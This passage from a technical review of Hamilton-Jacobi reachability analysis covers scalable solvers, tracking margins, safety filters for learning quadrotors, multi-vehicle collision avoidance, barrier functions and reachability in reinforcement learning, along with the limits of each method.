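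A shared disturbance, by contrast, makes the answer conservative. Each subsystem's computation uses the wind that is worst for that subsystem, although a single wind may not be the worst for both. The reconstructed set may then be larger than the true set for an obstacle, or smaller than the true set for a goal, so the guarantee still holds. This does not fix the cases in which a shared control already causes failure.

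### Treating missing variables as disturbances

Many systems have no self-contained subsystems. An engineer can still split them by leaving a variable out of a subsystem and treating it as a disturbance.

Herbert illustrates the problem with a Dubins car whose speed is a fourth state variable. The car's dynamics can be split exactly into subsystems, but for this example she treats them as if they could not, and leaves speed out of one subsystem and heading out of the other. If the missing variables can take any value, the calculation finds very few states from which the car is sure to reach its goal. She therefore divides the heading into 16 sections and the speed into two, and solves each subsystem once for every section of its missing variable.

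This recovered 21.7% of the volume of the true set, the states from which the car could succeed, in 86 seconds, compared with 12.7 hours for the full calculation. Finer sections help only up to a point, because each calculation leaves out trajectories that cross from one section to another. The resulting set is therefore too small, which is acceptable when it represents states that can reach a goal but dangerous when it represents states that could lead to hitting an obstacle, because some unsafe states would be treated as safe.

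Li and Chen developed a version for obstacles. They draw a graph that links each state variable to the variables on which its rate of change depends, and use it to choose the subsystems. One of their examples is a chain of four variables in which x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, x₃ that of x₂, and x₄ that of x₃, while the control changes x₄. A subsystem containing only x₁ and x₂ lacks x₃, on which the rate of change of x₂ depends. Their program computes the subsystems' tubes together, so one tube can supply bounds on a variable missing from another. The resulting unsafe tube includes every unsafe state but may also include some safe ones.

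### Solving for one state at a time

For a linear system, an engineer can find G at a single state without any grid. The generalized Hopf formula, one of the advances in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, turns the differential equation into an optimization problem. Let z be the state that the system would reach at time 0 with no inputs. In these coordinates, the Hamiltonian depends only on time and the gradient p. If g is convex, and under some technical conditions, then

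G(t,x) = max over p of [z·p − g\*(p) + ∫ H(s,p) ds]

where the integral runs from t to 0, and g\*(p) is the largest value of p·y − g(y) over all y. The search is over n numbers instead of kⁿ grid points.

We can check the formula on the earlier example of a point on a line, with |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1.5. There g(x) = |x| − 1, so g\*(p) is 1 when |p| ≤ 1 and infinite otherwise, and H = −0.5|p|. For x = 2.2 and two units of time, the formula gives the largest value of 2.2p − 1 − |p| for p between −1 and 1. This is 0.2, at p = 1, the same as before.

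The tutorial suggests adjusting one entry of p at a time and repeating the search from several starting points, because a single search may stop at a local maximum. Any p gives a lower bound on G, so an incomplete search can make a safe state look unsafe, which is harmless. But if the target is a goal, the same error can make it look reachable when it is not. The method also computes G only at the states queried, so it does not give the whole boundary of the set.

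Newer methods extend the formula to nonlinear systems by adding the error of a linear approximation to the disturbance (reviewed in Weekly and Bayen, *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, 2026). For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x differs from x by at most 0.021, so an engineer can replace dx/dt = sin x + a with dx/dt = x + a + e, where e is a disturbance within that bound. The guarantee holds as long as the state stays in that range. If x can range from −1.5 to 1.5, the bound on e rises to about 0.5, and the result becomes far more conservative. These methods are therefore most useful in high dimensions when the system is close to linear over the region that matters.

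### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can store an approximation of G in its weights, whose number need not grow exponentially with the dimension. The 2017 tutorial cites such networks for two- and three-dimensional systems. They needed less memory than a grid, but it was still unclear how they would scale and what guarantees they could offer.

Bansal and Tomlin (2021) applied *DeepReach* to a nine-dimensional collision problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem of driving through a narrow passage. The program picks random states and times and adjusts a neural network to reduce the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) includes a test on a 40-dimensional system. Its method also trains on approximate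 values of G that an optimizer computes at selected states, because the residual alone guides training poorly.

A bound on the largest residual is more useful than a small average, which still allows G to be inaccurate at some states. If the residual never exceeds ε and the network matches g at time 0, the error in G is at most ε|t|. With ε = 0.05 and two units of time, the error is at most 0.1, so any state to which the network assigns a value above 0.1 is safe. *Certified Approximate Reachability* (2025) uses a relationship of this kind. An automated solver searches the whole region for states where the residual is too large, and training continues on any it finds. If it finds none, this proves the bound, but the search also becomes harder as the dimension grows.

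Statistical certificates avoid the exhaustive search. An engineer draws random states that the network classifies as safe and simulates the learned controller from each. If 6,905 independent draws produce no failure, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such states fail. The number of draws does not depend on the dimension. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2024) also allows some failures in the sample, in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

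This is much less than the original method guarantees. The vehicle may often visit the failing states, and each simulation tests only one disturbance, which may not be the worst. Weekly and Bayen still describe neural value functions as fast to query but harder to certify than grid solutions.

### Faster solvers for small systems

Programmers have also made the grid method itself much faster. OptimizedDP, a Python library by Bui and colleagues, compiles the calculation into parallel code for ordinary processors. Its developers measured it as at least ten times as fast as ToolboxLS. Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab wrote hj_reachability, which is built on JAX, Google's software for fast numerical computing. Weekly and Bayen treat hj_reachability as the modern reference and compare their own solver for graphics processors with it.

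On one workstation graphics card, their solver computes the tube for the two-aircraft problem 112 times a second and the tube for a four-dimensional pursuit problem 61 times a second. On the same card, it is 5.9 to 17.5 times as fast as hj_reachability in single precision and 2.0 to 4.6 times as fast in double precision, which verification studies normally use. The double-precision version's two-aircraft tube matched the published one to within 0.04% in number of grid cells. Single precision is 21 to 33 times as fast as double on this card, and it shifts the tube's boundary by less than one grid cell.

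At these speeds, a robot can recompute its tube as conditions change. Engineers have usually computed a tube once, over minutes or hours, and stored it for the robot to look up. A stored tube is no longer a guarantee if the wind exceeds the assumed bounds or a new obstacle appears.

The solver handles only two to four dimensions. Its four-dimensional test used 31 points per axis, or about 920,000 points, and took 16 milliseconds. At the same time per point, six dimensions would take about 15 seconds, and ten would take over five months and need 3.3 petabytes of memory for a single copy of G. Each added axis of 31 points multiplies the computation by 31, so a 17.5-fold speed-up would not offset even one more axis.

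## Use in planning and robot learning, and as an introduction to the field

A drone in an unfamiliar building has to replan whenever it sees a new obstacle, and it has no time to solve a ten-dimensional game for each new plan. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* surveys several applications in which engineers solve a smaller game beforehand and the robot looks up the answer in flight.

### Planning with a simple model

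Fast planners usually treat a drone as a point that can change velocity instantly. Because a real drone cannot do this, it strays from the planned path, and wind pushes it further off. Engineers commonly leave a margin around obstacles, sized by judgement. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the margin instead.

They set up a pursuit game in which the drone, represented by its full model, chases the planner's point, while the point and the wind act to increase the distance between them. The score is the largest distance between the two during the chase. The game depends only on the drone's state relative to the point, so engineers can solve it before they know the route or the obstacles. If the value function converges as the time horizon grows, its minimum is the smallest error bound the drone can guarantee for all time.

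To see what determines the size of this error, suppose a cart tracks a point that moves along a line at up to 1 m/s, and the cart can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in either direction. When the point moves at full speed, the cart should follow one metre behind. If the point suddenly reverses, the cart needs two seconds to match its new velocity, and their relative position changes by two metres in that time. The cart is then one metre behind in the new direction of travel, so the error bound is one metre. The bound grows with the square of the point's speed, so a planner that moves at half the speed needs a quarter of the margin.

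In flight, the program enlarges each obstacle it senses by the error bound and plans a path for the point around the enlarged obstacles. The drone may use any controller while it is well inside the bound, but at the edge it must use the stored steering commands from the game.

Herbert and her co-authors tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that tracked a point with three. The point could move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and the wind could add up to 0.1 m/s. They solved the game by splitting it into one subsystem per axis. The error bound was 0.81 metres along each axis, so the planner had to treat any gap narrower than 1.62 metres as closed. The quadrotor had to travel 24 metres past fixed obstacles that it could sense only within two metres. It stayed within the bound throughout, and the region within the bound never touched an obstacle. Each cycle of sensing,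 planning and control took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. Because the simulated quadrotor and wind obeyed the model used in the game, the test could not show whether a real quadrotor would stay within 0.81 metres.

If the point can outrun the vehicle, the value function does not converge and no bound holds for all time. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, handle this case with a bound that grows by a known amount over time. They also pair the method with three planners, again in simulation. The method guarantees that the vehicle will stay close to any path it is given, but not that the planner will find one.

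### Letting a drone learn in flight

A learning controller has to try things out, and some of its early attempts would crash the vehicle. A safety filter lets another controller act freely and overrides it only when safety requires. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built such a filter for quadrotors that were learning to follow a changing target altitude. Their model has only two state variables, the altitude x₁ and the vertical speed x₂:

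dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = k a − c + b(x)

Here a is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and k and c are constants that account for the motor and gravity. The disturbance b(x) represents everything the model leaves out. Given a bound on b, the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation gives the states from which the vehicle can stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres.

The filter overrides the learner when the vehicle reaches the edge of this safe set, or when recent measurements make it too unlikely that the disturbance at the current state is within the assumed bound. Fisac and his co-authors estimate that probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

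The first flight started in mid-air with all the learner's parameters set to zero, so the quadrotor immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped the vehicle just above the floor. The two controllers alternated there for a while, which slowed the learning because the data showed the effects of the filter's commands instead of the learner's. After about 40 seconds the learner got the quadrotor to climb, and after 60 the quadrotor was roughly following the target.

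In the second flight, the program replaced its cautious initial bound with one estimated from ten seconds of data. The new bound was too optimistic, so the safe set was too large. Measurements soon approached the edge of the bound, and the filter repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the ground. A new estimate from 20 seconds of data gave a smaller safe set, and the filter did not intervene in this way again.

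In the third experiment, the designers switched on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight, creating a disturbance they had not allowed for in the design. The fan affected the quadrotor most strongly near the floor. With the check on the disturbance bound, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region. Without the check, it hit the ground repeatedly, even though the filter was still active at the edge of the safe set. In a caption, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* attributes the difference to online learning, but the learner was running in both flights.

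Fisac and colleagues prove that one version of the filter keeps the vehicle safe for all time with at least a chosen probability. That version requires computing the probability that the bound holds at every state on a surface at once, and numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points. The quadrotors therefore flew with a weaker version that checks only the current state. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the safe control will not reduce the computed safety value at that moment, but the vehicle could still crash later.

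### Fleets of vehicles

Ten drones with three state variables each form a 30-dimensional system, which is far too large to solve on a grid. Chen, Bansal and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder*, avoid the joint problem by ranking the vehicles. The first plans as if it were alone and reserves the space it will occupy at each moment. Each later vehicle treats the reservations of those ranked above it as moving obstacles. If wind prevents a vehicle from following an exact path, the vehicle reserves every position it might occupy. The ten drones then need ten three-dimensional calculations, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of drones.

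However, each path is optimal only for the given ranking. A low-ranking drone may have to leave a minute early to get through a gap, even if a higher-ranking one could have let it pass by waiting five seconds. The reservations also grow if the fleet has to be ready for a hostile intruder. The method allows one intruder at a time, for a limited period, and the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of vehicles. In a simulation with four planned vehicles and an intruder, the lowest-ranking vehicle had nearly arrived before the highest-ranking one set off.

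An intruder can also force the whole fleet to replan. *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder* (Bansal, Chen and Tomlin, 2017) presents a method that lets the designer set in advance the maximum number of vehicles that must replan, regardless of fleet size.

Another approach solves the game for two vehicles and combines the results. A vehicle following a pairwise solution is guaranteed to avoid only one other vehicle at a time, so *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) uses an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no choices, to choose which vehicle avoids which. The program never assigns two vehicles to avoid each other, since it is enough for one to avoid the other. With three vehicles in conflict, the first avoids the second, the second avoids the third,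 and the third avoids the first.

Chen, Shih and Tomlin prove that three vehicles stay safe if each starts outside the danger region for the vehicle it has to avoid. The proof cannot extend to four vehicles in the same way, because they form six pairs and each vehicle is responsible for avoiding only one other, which leaves at least two pairs uncovered. With eight vehicles, 20 of the 28 pairs are uncovered. They ran 200 simulations for each fleet size from three to eight. All vehicles reached their targets safely in the three-vehicle runs, and larger fleets did much better than when each vehicle avoided only its most threatening neighbour. The joint solution would cover every pair and might also keep vehicles safe from starting states that the three-vehicle theorem excludes.

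Pairwise results are more useful when a guarantee about part of the fleet is enough. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (2016), Chen, Zhou and Tomlin consider attackers who try to reach a target and defenders who try to catch them. They solve the four-dimensional game between one attacker and one defender, use it to find which attackers each defender can beat, and then match as many defenders as possible with different attackers they can beat. If four attackers face four defenders and three pairs result, at most one attacker can reach the target.

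In the example, the calculation took about 30 minutes on a laptop with 45 grid points per axis, or 4.1 million points. Solving the joint game would have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ points. All four defenders could be paired with an attacker, so no attacker would get through. A less computationally demanding two-dimensional approximation produced only three pairs. The pairwise method doesn't account for teamwork against a single attacker. If two defenders might trap an attacker whom neither could stop alone, it still counts that attacker as getting through.

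Traffic rules can make pairwise analysis sufficient more often. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes a project with NASA on "air highways", virtual routes along which drones fly in platoons. Each drone flies freely, leads a platoon or follows in one, and reachability analysis provides the controllers for switching between these roles. Because the traffic is orderly, a drone seldom has to avoid several others at once. Berkeley researchers tested the platoons with small quadrotors in their laboratory.

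### Wrong models and timid robots

The main objection to this approach, which Fisac and colleagues state themselves, is that every guarantee depends on the model. If the true disturbance exceeds its bound, as happened with the fan, the theorem no longer applies. The designer can choose a very wide bound to be certain, but then the safe set shrinks and the robot can do less.

Suppose a drone's full thrust would slow its fall at 5 m/s² with no disturbance. Falling at 2 m/s, the drone would need 0.4 metres to stop. If the disturbance can reduce this deceleration by 1.5 m/s², the filter must allow 0.57 metres. If it can reduce it by 4 m/s², the filter must allow two metres, which is most of the height of the room in the experiments. The drone would then have to stay near the ceiling or descend very slowly, even if the air were still.

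The filter doesn't interfere with the robot inside the safe set, so its caution isn't a problem there if the set is large enough for the task. The disturbance bound can also be learned from data, but the second quadrotor flight showed that a bound based on too little data can be too narrow. A tighter bound allows the robot more freedom of movement but is more likely to be wrong. Faster solvers let a robot recompute its safe set in flight, but the new bound still has to come from another source.

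### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a popular alternative for safety filters. Like barrier certificates, they prove safety without a reachable set, but the designer does not have to fix the controller first. A control barrier function h(x) is positive in the safe region and zero on its edge, and from every safe state some control must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for a chosen constant α > 0. The value of h can then fall toward zero but never cross it. For a robot that drives toward a wall at a speed it can set directly, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is four metres away and 0.5 m/s when it is one metre away. It slows down gradually, whereas a filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set brakes at the last moment.

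Enforcing the condition also takes little computation. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, the condition becomes a linear constraint on the control, and a small optimization can find the permitted control closest to the one the robot would otherwise apply. Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that this runs in real time, provided someone can find a barrier function.

Finding such a function can be hard. Altitude does not work as h for the falling drone, because a drone one centimetre above the floor and falling at 2 m/s has positive altitude but cannot avoid a crash. With a guaranteed deceleration of 3.5 m/s², h = x₁ − x₂²/7 works, which is the altitude minus the stopping distance. This function is zero along the edge of the safe set that a reachability calculation would find.

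Reachability can therefore construct the barrier function. Choi, Lee, Sreenath, Tomlin and Herbert did this in 2021 with control barrier-value functions. They multiply g at each future moment s by e^(α(s−t)) before taking the lowest value along the trajectory. The new value function B satisfies

min{∂B/∂t + H(x,∇B) + αB, g(x) − B} = 0

This is the equation for the tube with αB added. The exponential factor is always positive, so B has the same sign as the ordinary value function and describes the same safe set. The equation also makes the first term at least zero, so some control always meets the barrier condition, keeping dB/dt at or above −αB whatever the disturbance does. The designer must solve the equation on a grid, with the usual limit on dimension, but no longer has to guess a function.

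### Reachability in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, normally to maximize a sum of rewards. A sum is a poor measure of safety, because a thousand good moments can outweigh one crash. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the program should learn a value based on the worst moment instead:

G(x) = (1 − ρ) g(x) + ρ min{g(x), max over a of G(x′)}

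Here x′ is the next state after control a, and ρ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Discounting makes repeated updates converge, so the program can learn G from experience without a grid. As ρ approaches 1, the solution approaches the value function for the tube.

If ρ is too small, a robot can classify a state as safe even when failure is certain. Suppose a robot is certain to fail in k steps, with g = 2 until then and g = −1 from then on. The rule gives G = 2 − 3ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, G is negative up to three steps before failure but positive at four, so the robot would classify the state at four steps as safe. With ρ = 0.99, G is negative up to 40 steps before failure. Training therefore has to move ρ toward 1, and the network's approximation errors can cause further misclassifications.

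Ganai, Gao and Herbert reviewed this line of work in a 2024 survey. They note that the tutorial's examples reach ten dimensions, while learned controllers often handle systems with more than 20. A learned value function can be used in that many dimensions, but it lacks the guarantee of a grid solution.

### A safety layer under learned robot policies

In November 2026, Weekly and Bayen argued that the newest robots make reachability more necessary. Self-driving cars, humanoid robots and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, depend on large learned policies whose worst-case behaviour no one can establish by inspection. Weekly and Bayen would therefore add a reachability filter after the policy to let each proposed action through or replace it with a safe one. They call reachability the strongest available tool for this.

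The argument has force because the filter requires no knowledge of the policy, only the robot's state, a model of its motion and a bound on the disturbance. These requirements are hard to meet for a humanoid with dozens of joints, and Weekly and Bayen's solver handles at most four dimensions. The filter also takes the state as given, so it cannot avoid a pedestrian the cameras miss. Their demonstration simulates a fleet of six quadcopters responding to wildfires and includes no learned policy. They also describe an alternative, the predictive safety filter, which plans a short safe trajectory at each step and does not need to compute the tube.

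### How later researchers use the tutorial

The twelve-page tutorial collected material that newcomers would otherwise have had to gather from separate papers on games, numerical methods and robots. Its appendix led readers directly to working code. Chen and Tomlin published a fuller review in 2018, with drone traffic as its main application. Ganai, Gao and Herbert used the tutorial as a benchmark for the size of system that the older methods could handle.

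Much of this attention comes from people close to the original work. Herbert co-wrote both the tutorial and the 2024 survey. Hirsch and colleagues, who called the framework "central to safety-critical control" in August 2026, belong to her group. Bayen helped write the 2005 paper on which the tutorial is based. Their continued use of the method shows that research on it is active, but is not independent evidence that it makes robots safer.

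The experiments provide more direct evidence, though on a small scale. The learning quadrotors and the platoons flew in laboratories, while the ten-dimensional planner and the larger fleets were tested in simulation. The missing convexity condition shows that wide use did not guarantee correct theory.
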